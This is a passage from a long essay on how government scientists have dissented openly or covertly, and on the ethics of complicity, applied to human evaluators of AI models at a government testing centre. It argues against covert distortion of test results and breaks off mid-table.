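An official whose private advice changes nothing can object openly without resigning. Government scientists have done this more often than most officials, and in 2025 hundreds of them signed letters against their own agencies' policies. An AI evaluator can learn from their experience how much protection she would have, what might happen to her, and whether her superiors would change the policy.

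### Ways to object

| Form of dissent | What it offers | What it does not offer |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scientific disagreement | A dated record, and sometimes a review by other experts | Any power to stop the decision, or any promise of publication |
| Scientific integrity complaint | An inquiry into whether someone altered or suppressed findings | A remedy when superiors accept the findings and ignore them |
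| Complaint to an inspector general | An investigator outside her chain of command, who normally keeps her name confidential | A binding ruling, since inspectors general can only recommend |
| Protected disclosure to Congress | A legal bar on retaliation for reporting serious wrongdoing | Cover for ordinary policy disagreements or for some classified material |
| Signed public letter | Constitutional protection for speaking as a citizen | Cover for statements made as part of her job, or for confidential information |

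Recording a disagreement carries the least risk. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel reviews it, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. A procedure like this suits disputes about measurement, such as whether evaluators gave a model enough attempts at a task.

Scientific integrity rules forbid officials to suppress or alter findings for political reasons. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", directing agencies to drop the Biden administration's changes to these rules and to put a senior political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations. A scientist who complains that a political appointee removed her finding may now have to persuade another appointee. Inspectors general are more independent, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them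 in his first week back in office.

The Whistleblower Protection Act bars agencies from punishing most federal employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a breach of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 2012 the act has also covered reports that censorship of research is causing one of these problems. An evaluator who reports that her director deleted evidence that a model could help someone attack a water supply has a much better claim than one who tells a congressional committee that her director cut the testing budget, since the cut is probably a policy choice.

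A government employee who signs a public letter relies mainly on the First Amendment for protection. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), courts weigh her right to speak as a citizen on a matter of public concern against the government's interest in running its services. The First Amendment generally doesn't protect what she says as part of her job. CBS News' *Judge lets Pentagon move forward with firing Stars and Stripes journalists* describes a September 2026 ruling on staff of the military's newspaper. Two of them had given interviews their paper had approved in advance, and the judge thought they had probably spoken as employees. Getting permission to speak can therefore weaken an official's constitutional claim.

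### The Bethesda Declaration at NIH

On 9 June 2025, more than 300 current and former staff of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, sent a letter to its director, Jay Bhattacharya. They modelled it on the Great Barrington Declaration, the 2020 letter in which he and two colleagues attacked Covid-19 lockdowns. Ellgren (2025) recalled that Bhattacharya had called dissent "the very essence of science" at his Senate confirmation hearing.

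The letter appears in full in 27 UNIHTED's *The Bethesda Declaration* (2025), published by a group of current and former NIH workers. The signers asked Bhattacharya to do five things:

- restore grants that NIH had delayed or ended for political reasons;
- let research with vetted foreign partners continue;
- restore independent peer review;
- drop a flat 15% cap on payments for research overheads;
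- reinstate essential staff.

The Bethesda Declaration, a 2025 letter from NIH staff to their director, Jay Bhattacharya, counted 2,100 cancelled grants worth about $9.5 billion. It argued that stopping a $5 million study when it was 80% complete wasted $4 million rather than saving $1 million. It also told Bhattacharya that he had a legal duty to spend the money Congress had provided. A committee or a court could check these claims.

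Bhattacharya replied that the letter contained "fundamental misconceptions", according to Fierce Biotech's *300-plus NIH staffers demand director reverse funding and workforce cuts*. He still met some of the signers on 21 July. The signers say in their follow-up report, 27 UNIHTED's *The Bethesda Declaration* (2026), that he then largely ignored their concerns. His department says he remains willing to talk.

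Most signers kept their jobs without punishment. The exception was Jenna Norton, one of the organisers. Michigan Public's *She criticized President Trump during the shutdown* (2025) reported that NIH put her on leave that November, after the government shutdown ended. She had criticised the administration before and during the shutdown, so the letter may not have been the main reason. Democrats on the House energy and commerce committee wrote to NIH that the leave was illegal retaliation. NIH reinstated her about six months later.

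The signers won little on policy. R&D World reported in June 2026 that NIH had moved from cancelling grants in large numbers to having scientists reword them. Norton said staff received spreadsheets of grants that an algorithm had flagged for certain terms. Jeremy Berg, a former NIH official, found that more than 700 multi-year grants were retitled in 2025 to avoid words such as "equity". Bhattacharya denies that NIH has a list of banned words. NIH did create a new way to fund foreign partnerships, but a programme director who had signed the letter called it burdensome and said staff had no say in its design.

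Courts achieved more than the letter did. A federal judge had blocked the 15% cap two months before the signers objected to it, and other rulings restored some cancelled grants. According to Government Executive (2026), 74 current and former staff published the follow-up report in June 2026, 39 of them under their own names. By then NIH had lost about a fifth of its workforce.

### The EPA declaration and its punishment

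Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a similar letter on 30 June 2025. ClickOrlando (2025) reported that more than 170 employees signed by name and about 100 anonymously, and that outside supporters included 20 Nobel laureates. The *Declaration of Dissent* (2025) accused the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, of undermining public trust, ignoring scientific consensus to benefit polluters, abandoning vulnerable communities, dismantling the research office and creating a culture of fear. The employees said they had signed in a personal capacity, in their own time and without agency resources.

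Three days later, the EPA put about 140 of the signers on leave. Zeldin said the agency had "zero tolerance" for bureaucrats who undermined an agenda that voters had backed. He also objected that the signers had used their official job titles in a letter "riddled with misinformation".

EPA's own experts had advised against punishment. Bogardus (2026), in *Zeldin disciplined EPA dissenters after ethics office found no 'concern'*, published emails in which the head of the ethics office concluded that the employees were simply exercising their right to express opinions. A second article, *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite 'legal risk' warning*, reported that an agency lawyer, Nate Nichols, had found that the letter appeared to meet the *Pickering* test and had advised against any action that might look like retaliation. EPA replied that this was preliminary advice about the risk of being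 sued and did not apply to any particular employee.

The agency searched signers' work computers and email accounts, and made them answer a survey asking whether they had used government equipment to read or sign the letter. It eventually charged them with "conduct unbecoming of a federal employee". The union counted nine employees removed for misconduct, six probationary employees dismissed and more than 50 suspended for two weeks without pay. Twenty-two senators demanded reinstatement in a letter that put the number fired at 20 (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026).

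One dismissal notice cited the employee's "public-facing" role as a reason (Government Executive, 2025, *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB*). Six of those who appealed, including an epidemiologist and a coordinator of hazardous waste clean-ups, had worked at the agency for 10 to 40 years. Seven other fired signers sued in July 2026, claiming that EPA chose them because they had fewer job protections (Wagner, 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*). Fifteen suspended employees had complained to the Office of Special Counsel in April (Mehta, 2026, *EPA Staff Challenge Suspensions Over Critical Open Letter*). In September the union also sued, alleging that EPA had ended the union's contract partly to make the signers easier to discipline (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*). None of these cases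 had produced a reported ruling by early December.

Zeldin's democratic argument has some force against the letter's complaints about deregulation and support for electric cars, since an elected government may choose both policies. But the signers only told the public that they disagreed, and voters can ignore them. They had not refused any instruction or blocked any decision. An agency can reasonably ask staff to leave their job titles off such a letter, but firing an epidemiologist with decades of service for including hers is much harder to justify.

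Federal staff who signed similar dissent letters under the same president were treated very differently, depending largely on the luck of who ran their agency. PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026) compares five agencies. PEER represents some of the fired EPA staff, but others have confirmed the main facts. Signers at NASA and the National Science Foundation faced no discipline. FEMA put more than a dozen on paid leave for eight months and then took them back.

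The EPA letter did not change the agency's course either. Less than three weeks after the signers warned that Zeldin was dismantling the Office of Research and Development, EPA announced it would close the office.

### The departures from CDC

At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), open dissent ended in dismissal and resignation. The Senate confirmed Susan Monarez, a career scientist, as director in July 2025. Within weeks she clashed with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, over vaccines. The White House fired her on 27 August after she refused to resign, according to CIDRAP's *CDC director fired after she 'refused to rubber-stamp' Kennedy's vaccine directives*. She later told a Senate committee that Kennedy had wanted her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance, regardless of the evidence, but Kennedy denied it.

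Debra Houry, the chief medical officer, then resigned, along with Demetre Daskalakis and Daniel Jernigan, who ran the centres for immunisation and emerging diseases. Jennifer Layden, another senior official, had left earlier that week. They had no joint list of demands, but Houry wrote that CDC's science should never be "censored or subject to political pauses", as NOTUS's *Top CDC Officials Resigned After Trump Administration Said It Fired Susan Monarez* reported. In a letter published by Inside Medicine, Daskalakis offered to stay two weeks to help with the handover. Staff walked out of the Atlanta headquarters to applaud them.

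Kennedy did not change direction. In December his vaccine advisers, whom he had appointed after dismissing the previous panel, voted to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. The departures probably had more effect outside the federal government. A week after them, California, Oregon and Washington announced that they would coordinate their own vaccine recommendations, citing political interference at CDC. The states already distrusted Kennedy, but they could now point to direct testimony from senior scientists.

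### When earlier dissenters had more success

EPA staff had faced a hostile head before. Anne Gorsuch, whom Ronald Reagan appointed in 1981, cut the agency's budget and its enforcement of pollution laws. Hugh Kaufman, who worked on hazardous waste, criticised her publicly while still employed there. Other staff passed documents to journalists, to congressional committees and to William Drayton, a former EPA official who ran a campaign against the cuts. In December 1982 the House of Representatives held Gorsuch in contempt for withholding papers on the clean-up of toxic waste sites. She resigned the following March, and Reagan brought back William Ruckelshaus, the agency's respected first head.

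The staff of 1982 had help that the signers of 2025 lacked, because the opposing party controlled the House and could demand documents. Several committees were investigating at once, and Kaufman and his colleagues could tell them what to ask for. Reagan was also about to seek re-election. But much of the material came from anonymous leaks, so open dissent deserves only part of the credit.

Brazil's space research institute, INPE, uses satellite images to track the clearing of the Amazon rainforest. In July 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro called its figures lies and suggested that its director, Ricardo Galvão, was working for a foreign organisation. Galvão publicly defended the data, and the government dismissed him in early August. But the images were public, so outside researchers could analyse them independently. INPE's more precise annual survey, published that November, supported Galvão,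 putting deforestation about 30% above the previous year's level and at its highest since 2008.

Deforestation continued to rise for two more years. Independent data kept the government from hiding the problem but did not make it act. After Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, the new president made Galvão head of Brazil's main research funding council.

### How many scientists keep quiet

Public letters reveal little about the scientists who decided not to sign. The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, a union, published the largest Canadian survey, *The Big Chill* (2013), after Stephen Harper's government had required many federal scientists to get approval before talking to journalists. The union invited 15,398 scientists, and 4,069 (26%) replied. Of those, 90% felt that they could not speak freely to the media about their work, and 24% said someone had asked them to exclude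 or alter information for non-scientific reasons.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, surveyed more than 63,000 federal scientists in 2018. About 4,200 replied, or just under 7%. Roughly a fifth of those who answered the relevant question said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, without being told to. Angry scientists may have been more likely to reply and frightened ones less likely, so that share is not a reliable estimate for the whole workforce, but the replies do show that hundreds of scientists censored themselves.

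Vague rules can lead researchers to censor themselves even without a direct threat. Norton told R&D World that people who don't know where the line is will guess, and then "take five steps back". She advised researchers to write their applications as they always had, because if everyone drops a word that officials might screen for, nobody can find out whether officials are screening for it.

Repealing such rules does not restore candour at once. Justin Trudeau's government lifted the Canadian restrictions in 2015, and the union won scientists a contractual right to speak about their work. In a 2017 survey, 53% of the roughly 3,000 respondents still felt unable to speak freely to the media, though the response rate was below a fifth.

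Many American scientists have left government. *Ginexi Written Testimony* (Ginexi, 2026) cites an analysis by the journal *Science*, which found that US research agencies lost 11 scientists with doctorates for every one they hired between 2025 and January 2026. The net loss was more than 4,000, and NIH alone lost 1,112. These counts include retirements and dismissals, so they don't show how many people left in protest.

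### Saving data and methods

Scientists who expect a hostile government to remove their work can often preserve it legally if it is already public. Volunteers and university libraries copied federal websites before and after Trump's second inauguration, and Harvard Law School's library archived more than 300,000 datasets listed on the government's data portal. When EPA took down EJScreen, a mapping tool that combined pollution and population data, outside groups rebuilt it from public copies within weeks.

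Methods are harder to save, because people know things about a dataset that they never wrote down. In May 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating its database of disasters that had cost at least a billion dollars. Adam Smith, who had run the database, left the agency and restarted the work at Climate Central, a non-profit research group. He could do this because the method was published and he knew how to apply it.

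Officials may not take the government's unpublished records home, and removing or destroying them can be a crime. But a scientist can publish her methods through the normal approval process, deposit data in an approved public archive, write full documentation and make sure the agency files its records properly. She should do this early, while her superiors still regard it as routine.

Archived copies cannot replace work that has stopped. Rui Carlos Pereira de Sá, an NIH programme director, told R&D World about a study that had about 80% of its data when NIH ended the foreign collaboration behind it. An archive can preserve those data but cannot supply the remaining 20%. Grist's *The fight for the heart of the US Environmental Protection Agency* describes a threat to EPA's programme for assessing the dangers of chemicals. Copies of its old assessments will survive, but someone still has to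 assess new chemicals.

### What AI evaluators can use

A large number of signatures was not enough in 2025. Signing together may have protected some people at NIH, but at EPA the named signatures gave managers a list of people to investigate. Independent data helped Galvão establish the facts, and Congress helped the EPA staff of 1982 force Gorsuch out. Open dissent seems most likely to change policy when the dissenter has evidence that others can check and an ally with the power to demand answers.

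AI evaluators often lack evidence that outsiders can check, because few people can test an unreleased model with its safeguards off, whereas anyone can study a satellite image. Evaluators may also hold developers' trade secrets, and officials who disclose these without authority commit a crime. Stephanie Rapp-Tully, an employment lawyer, told Bogardus that the First Amendment would not protect disclosing some material, such as classified information. The testing centre is also small, so signing a letter anonymously would do little to protect evaluators if only a few people could have known the facts in it.

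Freely downloadable models are an exception, because if superiors suppressed an assessment of a model like GLM-5.2, outside researchers could run similar tests themselves. An evaluator can help them by getting her unit to publish its test methods in advance. For closed models, outsiders depend on the developer or on another government's testers, such as the British institute.

She can also object publicly to a policy without revealing results. For example, she could sign a letter, in her own time and without giving her job title, arguing that the centre should resume publishing its reports. The *Pickering* test ought to favour her, but after the EPA case she could not count on her agency to follow its lawyers' advice.

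Congress is usually the better audience for a suppressed finding, and from January 2027 its committees will have chairs who are more willing to listen. But the Whistleblower Protection Act covers classified disclosures to Congress only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. A result that the Commerce Department classified might qualify. If the National Security Agency classified it, she would need to use the separate procedures for intelligence matters, which usually begin with an inspector general, and she should see a lawyer with the right clearance before she tells anyone what the test found.

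## Whether to resist covertly

An official whose open objections fail may consider covert resistance, which means secretly obstructing a superior's decision. It can involve deliberate delay, leaving facts out of a briefing, leaking papers or quietly doing a job badly. An official who objects openly gives her superiors the chance to answer or overrule her. If she lawfully refuses an order, she tells them so and gives her legal reason. A protected whistleblower may keep her name from her colleagues, but she takes her evidence to a body legally authorised to receive it.

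The same request can be honest or covert, depending on the official's reasons. An evaluator who asks for another month of testing because the results are unclear is giving advice. If the results are clear and she asks because she hopes the policy will change within the month, she is deceiving her director about the evidence.

### Guerrilla government

In *Guerrilla Employees*, O'Leary (2010) uses the term "guerrilla government" for career officials who work against their superiors' wishes and usually choose, for strategic reasons, not to go public. *The ethics of dissent* (O'Leary, 2020) describes guerrillas ranging from "constructive contributors" to "deviant destroyers".

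Mark Felt, the FBI's second-ranking official during Watergate, is a well-known guerrilla who secretly helped Washington Post reporters investigate the Nixon White House. Nextgov's *Leaders urged to manage dissent* (2006) mentions him in its account of an earlier edition of the book. Nixon had passed Felt over for FBI director, so he may have had more than one motive. Because Felt hid his role until 2005, the public could not weigh those motives while the events still mattered.

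O'Leary thinks managers cause some covert dissent themselves. In the University of Kansas' *How public organizations can manage dissent to avoid possible leaks, 'guerrilla government'* (2017), she predicted that the new Trump administration would cause more of it by restricting what professionals could say.

Other research suggests that sabotage is rare. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), the political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates found that most officials worked hard and few undermined policy, largely because they and their colleagues believed in the work. They drew on surveys of federal employees and studies of police officers and social workers. In *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (2018), Ingber judged unlawful resistance "exceedingly rare". She noted that most leaks come from the White House and other senior officials, who know reporters and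 face milder punishment, while junior staff tend to regard leaking as disloyal.

Excessive obedience may be the more common failing. Zgur (2026) argues in *The obedience dilemma* that frontline officials tend to follow even unlawful orders when the law conflicts with their organisation's discipline. The main example is Slovenia, where officials in 1992 removed about 25,000 residents from the official register, leaving many without legal status. Zgur chose this case because it fits the argument well, so it doesn't show how often officials obey such orders. By contrast, researchers who count sabotage tend to undercount it, because successful saboteurs don't get caught and few admit to it in surveys.

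### The democratic objection

Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that a president must be able to place "implicit faith" in his chief subordinates. An official who secretly obstructs a lawful policy replaces the voters' choice with her own. Her secrecy also keeps the president from answering her objection and voters from removing her for her part in the decision.

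Hidden obstruction also spoils the evidence voters use to judge a government. If a policy fails after officials have quietly slowed it down, voters can't tell whether the idea was bad or the officials wrecked it. The president takes the blame for work he didn't control. If the officials were mistaken about the policy, nobody can correct them.

Appealing to conscience does not answer this objection, because officials' consciences differ. The Civitas Institute, a conservative research group, criticised immigration researcher David Bier's February 2026 post, which called for service members to refuse unethical orders even when they were legal. Officers who consider abortion unethical and officers who consider deportation unethical could both use Bier's rule to resist opposite policies. Ingber points out that internal constraints also hindered President Obama's plan to close the prison at Guantanamo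 Bay.

Ingber rejects an extreme version of this view, in which officials must do whatever the president wants, because it would require them to break the law if he wished. She cites reports that border agents defied court orders to halt deportations under the 2017 travel ban. She also notes that Congress gives many officials their duties directly, so an official who insists on a legal requirement is often following an elected body's instructions. This answers the charge that resistance is always undemocratic, but it does little to justify resisting in secret.

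### What law, oath and profession permit

Ingber sorts resistance into four zones according to its legality:

| Zone | Example | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires it | Refusing to doctor a report unlawfully | Punishing the official would usually be illegal |
| The official has authority to do it | Questioning a plan, writing a dissenting memo, protected whistleblowing | Usually the same for career staff |
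| She lacks authority, but it is not a crime | Refusing to defend a policy in court because she disagrees with it | Reassignment or dismissal |
| The law forbids it | Leaking classified information without protection | Possible prosecution |

The same act can fall into different zones depending on the official's purpose. An evaluator who refuses to change a report is in the first zone if the change would falsify a result, but in the third if she refuses only because she dislikes the new policy the report describes. Ingber thinks a weighty purpose, such as stopping an illegal act, can justify more aggressive methods than a policy disagreement can.

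Some acts that look like sabotage are legitimate. In Nixon's last days as president, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders not to carry out a nuclear order from Nixon without checking first. Ingber found that accounts from the time describe a milder instruction that orders should go through the normal chain of command. Schlesinger had the authority to insist on that. Nixon never gave such an order, so nobody knows what Schlesinger would have done.

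The law most clearly protects officials who refuse unlawful orders. *Civil Servant Suits*, a Yale Law Journal article, argues that federal employees have a right to resist such orders, though they seldom use it, and that they could ask courts to rule on disputed ones. One of its examples is *Crane*, in which immigration agents challenged Obama's policy of sparing some young immigrants from deportation. Such a lawsuit puts the objection before a judge and lets the government reply, but it would not help an agent who secretly hid the files.

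Federal employees also swear to support the Constitution, and the oath does not mention the president. The oath supports an official's refusal to take part in an unconstitutional act. But it does not give her final authority over what the Constitution means, and it does not justify resisting a lawful policy she considers foolish.

Professional duty, as a ground for objecting, matters most to scientists and engineers, because they would have few objections to raise if only legal ones were permitted. They can cite it when they refuse to falsify a measurement or to sign a conclusion that the evidence contradicts. It can't justify distorting a measurement for a good cause, because professional standards forbid that too.

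Nou, in *Civil Servant Disobedience*, asks when officials may go further and openly defy an instruction. Michael Herz's review in Jotwell, an online law journal, lists her conditions. Political appointees must have stopped listening to career staff, and the official must have tried every internal remedy that was not futile. The official must also keep to their own field and its professional norms, and accept the legal consequences. Their superiors must have clearly violated a value such as legality, scientific integrity or morality. Herz would add that the response should be proportionate to the wrong. Covert resistance fails the condition of accepting the legal consequences, because someone who hides an act is trying to avoid them. Nou concludes that even open disobedience is usually hard to justify.

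A defender of covert methods could reply that the official channels no longer work. Reuters' *At Trump's DOJ, watchdogs gutted as misconduct complaints soar* found that the Justice Department's ethics office received 1,666 complaints in fiscal 2025 and opened seven investigations. Erez Reuveni, a dismissed government lawyer, complained that the inspector general had sent his allegations to that same office. *DOJ whistleblower complains to Congress that internal watchdog isn't doing its job* (Polantz, 2026) reported that he then took his case to Congress. His case shows that an official who finds the internal channels useless can still have a lawful alternative.

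Leaking is the hardest case for the democratic objection. Ingber argues that leaking makes the government more accountable because the leaker tries to change a policy by telling the public about it, whereas a secret delay keeps voters uninformed. But a leaker also chooses which documents to release and when, and can mislead voters even with genuine documents, for example by leaking half the evidence the week before an election.

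### The anonymous article of 2018

On 5 September 2018 the New York Times published *I am part of the resistance inside the Trump administration*, an unsigned article by a senior official. The author claimed that many senior officials were "working diligently from within" to frustrate parts of the president's agenda, and described rambling meetings and reckless decisions that staff had to reverse. He was not on the left and praised the administration's tax cuts and deregulation. He also claimed that cabinet members had whispered early on about using the 25th Amendment, which lets the vice president and cabinet declare a president unable to do his job, but had decided against it to avoid a constitutional crisis.

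One of the article's few specific examples of resistance concerned Russia. The author wrote that Trump had been reluctant to expel so many Russian spies after a poisoning in Britain, and that his national security team "knew better". This example illustrates the democratic objection well, because elected presidents are entitled to decide how to treat Russia. The officials had also considered a lawful and public way to remove a president they thought unfit, but chose to resist him secretly and leave him in office.

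Trump called the op-ed "gutless" and his press secretary told the author to resign, according to the Associated Press' *Bombshell anonymous NYT op-ed claims Trump staffers 'resisting' the president* (2018). Vice President Mike Pence and many cabinet members publicly denied writing it, and the White House began a leak investigation.

The author was Miles Taylor, the deputy chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security. He became chief of staff there in February 2019, left that September and published an anonymous book, *A Warning*, in November. In August 2020, by then an open critic of Trump, he falsely denied on CNN that he was the author. He admitted it about a week before the election, after voters had gone two years without knowing who was making these claims.

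In April 2025, Trump issued *Addressing Risks Associated with an Egregious Leaker and Disseminator of Falsehoods* (White House, 2025), which accused Taylor of inventing the resistance and illegally publishing classified conversations. It suspended any security clearances held by Taylor or by people at organisations associated with him, including the University of Pennsylvania, and ordered the Homeland Security secretary to review Taylor's time in government. Price (2025), in *Trump signs orders targeting ‘Anonymous’ author and former top cybersecurity official*, quotes Trump comparing Taylor to a traitor.

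That June, Taylor asked two inspectors general to investigate the order. Santana (2025), in *An ex-Homeland Security official under Trump wrote an anonymous op-ed*, reported Taylor's account that he had stepped away from work, his wife had gone back to work to help pay the bills, and someone had published the location of their home. His lawyer claimed in a letter that former colleagues had lost government jobs because of their connection with him. In an early 2026 interview with Zeteo, *This Is What Happens When Trump Declares You an Enemy*, Taylor also described death threats against his family.

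By November 2026 there was no public sign of a charge against Taylor, who was still criticising Trump through his advocacy group, Defiance. Burris reported in *Leaker dismantles MAGA’s Katie Miller for trying to destroy his life* that Taylor said the order was meant to scare other critics and had failed.

Trump also retaliated against an official who dissented openly, so secrecy doesn't explain all of this. On the day he signed the order against Taylor, he signed another to investigate Chris Krebs, the former head of the government's cybersecurity agency. Krebs had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election under his own name, and Trump had fired him for it more than four years earlier.

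### The backlash

Taylor's article cast suspicion on every senior official because it claimed that many of them were secretly resisting but named none. Ingber found that incoming leaders may already exclude career staff from decisions until the staff have earned their trust. A public boast of hidden resistance gives those leaders a reason to exclude staff for longer, and they lose the staff's expert advice in the meantime.

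People who have done nothing secret can also come under this suspicion. Just Security's *Bureaucratic Resistance and the Deep State Myth* describes official guidance that treated discussion of "#Resistance" at work as a breach of the Hatch Act, which limits federal employees' political activity. In 2026 the Justice Department was still trying to prove that former law enforcement and intelligence officials had conspired against Trump. Boston 25 News' *Trump's 'grand conspiracy' probe presses on with subpoenas* reported that the lead prosecutor, Joseph diGenova, left in September after five months without charging anyone. Much of the inquiry concerned official FBI investigations that earlier reviews had examined.

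Critics of resistance also blame it for Schedule F, the job category that weakened dismissal protections. The October 2020 order that created the category cited long delays and substandard work by career staff, but as poor performance rather than resistance. Its January 2025 successor claimed that career employees had resisted and undermined their leaders in numerous cases. James Sherk, a White House adviser who helped to develop Schedule F, had published a collection of such cases in 2022, including slow work, withheld information and leaks.

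The administration's language therefore changed more than its policy did. Trump had signed an order to speed up dismissals in May 2018, more than three months before Taylor's article. Taylor was a political appointee whom Trump could already fire at will, so Schedule F would not have affected him. Frustration with career staff probably helped produce Schedule F, and Sherk's examples suggest that its designers believed the problem was real. But they also wanted stronger presidential control for its own sake, and stories of sabotage gave them a convenient public argument for it. If O'Leary is right that suppressing professionals produces more guerrillas, the new powers may create some of the resistance they were meant to end.

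### Why secrecy costs AI evaluators more

Covert resistance in most offices damages one policy, but in AI evaluation it damages the measurements, which are the main thing an evaluation unit has to offer. Suppose an evaluator thinks the government is too relaxed about a new model and makes a borderline result look slightly worse to delay the model's release. If anyone finds out, her earlier reports become suspect too, including the accurate ones.

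Even a modest suspicion that an evaluator fakes warnings can make its honest warnings much less credible. For example, if one model in ten is dangerous, and an honest test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, a flagged model has a 67% chance of being dangerous. If officials believe there is a one in five chance that the evaluator would flag a model whatever the test found, the same warning implies only a 30% chance of danger. A sceptical minister could reasonably ignore it, even if the evaluator had been honest.

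Outsiders usually can't check an evaluator's results by repeating the test. If an evaluator at the US testing centre leaked developers' secrets, the developers could withdraw the centre's access to their unreleased models. The unit is so small that one hidden act could also put all her colleagues under suspicion.

Other governments would become wary as well. Ingber observes that foreign officials value an American counterpart only while she can speak for her leadership. Around the 2017 transition, American intelligence officials reportedly warned Israeli colleagues about sharing secrets with the incoming administration. The Israeli officials were shocked, and their political leaders ignored the warning. A US evaluator who privately told British testers to distrust her government's published results might get a similar response, and if the testers did believe her, they would have reason to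 doubt her own results too.

The next government would have the same problem. A president who favours strict AI testing would want evidence his predecessor's officials could not dismiss as partisan. If evaluators had secretly exaggerated dangers under a hostile government, he could not be sure they would stop once he took office.

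## Weighing complicity against the good done by staying

An official who rules out secret obstruction can still stay, work honestly and soften policies where she can. But some of her work will then serve policies she thinks are wrong. She has to judge how much responsibility she shares for them, and whether the good she does by staying makes up for it.

### The chemist and the weapons job

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known version of this problem in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), his debate with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, and his wife works to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the older chemist replies that the laboratory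 will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, George is an unemployed chemist with a family to support. He is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes, and a more zealous chemist will take it if he refuses. A utilitarian, who judges an act by how much happiness it produces overall, would tell George to accept, because the research would go more slowly, his family would be better off, and refusing would protect nobody. Officials who stay because a worse person would replace them are making the same argument.

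If the older chemist is right about the facts, the argument shows that George can't claim he refused in order to hold back weapons research, because his refusal speeds it up. But Williams could stipulate the facts, and a real official has to guess them. Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, criticises an official who assumed that a zealot would get his job, even though the superior who would have chosen the successor partly sympathised with the official. At the US testing centre, which has complained of a shortage of candidates, an evaluator who left might not be replaced.

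The argument also relies on George being a half-hearted weapons researcher. Working slowly on purpose would deceive his employer, while doing the job properly might advance the research almost as much as his rival would. An official's private dislike of a policy makes no difference by itself, but she can honestly do better than her likely replacement by giving better advice or refusing improper orders.

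Comparing outcomes also does not settle who is responsible for them. Luban allows that "someone else would have done it" may sometimes reduce a person's guilt, but he thinks "it would be insane to deny causation". If George develops a weapon, he is the person who developed it, even if someone else would have taken the job.

### Integrity

Williams mainly objected to a doctrine he called negative responsibility, which holds that if only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George would then have to answer for his rival's research as if it were his own. Williams thought this ignored the common belief that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions.

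Williams also thought that people can't treat some commitments, such as a cause they have built part of their lives around, as one preference among many. The utilitarian tells George to set aside his opposition to these weapons because another man's plans have changed the calculation. Williams considered this an attack on George's integrity in the literal sense, because it cuts George off from the convictions behind his actions.

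A utilitarian may call George squeamish. Williams admitted that this charge is unsettling but thought it missed the point. The utilitarian treats George's revulsion as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against the benefits of the job, but George feels it because he believes the work is wrong. He may be mistaken about that, but calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is.

Williams concluded that George would be wrong to take the job, but he did not think integrity should always come first. In his second example, a traveller called Jim meets a captain who is about to have 20 innocent villagers shot. The captain offers to free 19 if Jim shoots one, and the villagers beg him to accept. Williams thought that Jim should probably do it, though not for the utilitarian's reasons alone. Jim can save particular people from certain death, while George can only slow research that might harm people in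 the future. An official deciding whether to stay is usually closer to George's position.

Pomona College's course notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) give the utilitarian reply that George should also ask whether his commitment is worth having. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* asks whether morality might sometimes require people to give up projects that matter greatly to them. Both points apply to an official who has devoted her career to strict AI regulation. She may be wrong about how much regulation is needed, and her deep commitment is not evidence that she is right.

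### Guilt when many people contribute

The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in a 1973 essay, *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands*, that a leader can do the right thing and still be guilty of a wrong. In his example, a political leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who may know where other rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around a city. Walzer thought the order might be right, but that a good person would feel guilty afterwards and would not pretend that the good result had made torture acceptable. He also wanted such leaders to answer for what they had done, although he saw that nobody was in a good position to punish them.

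Officials who work on AI seldom face such extreme choices, but the same reasoning can apply. Suppose an official agrees to drop a safeguard that protects hospital patients in return for keeping one that protects power stations. If this was the best bargain available, she may have been right to make it. The patients still have a complaint against her, and she owes them an honest account of the bargain and an effort to restore the safeguard when she can.

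Walzer's leader makes the decision himself, while most officials contribute a small part to decisions that others make. Dennis Thompson, another political theorist, called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article. He thought officials were personally responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act from excusable ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected holding only the person at the top responsible, because ministers often know little about what their departments do. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because then no particular person has to answer for anything.

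Christopher Kutz, whose book *Complicity* (2000) Luban discusses, goes further by holding people accountable for a group's wrong if they intentionally took part in the project, even if their contribution made no difference to the result. On this view, the replacement argument can't clear an official of complicity, though it may still give her a good reason to stay.

### How much complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). As Luban explains, they ask how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the person is for her part in it (which depends on what she knew and whether she had a choice), how much she contributed, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

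Suppose that developers must by law report dangerous test results to the government before they release an AI model, and that a new minister wants to abolish this rule. Three officials work on the change:

| | Technical evaluator | Drafter of the new rule | Spokesperson |
|---|---|---|---|
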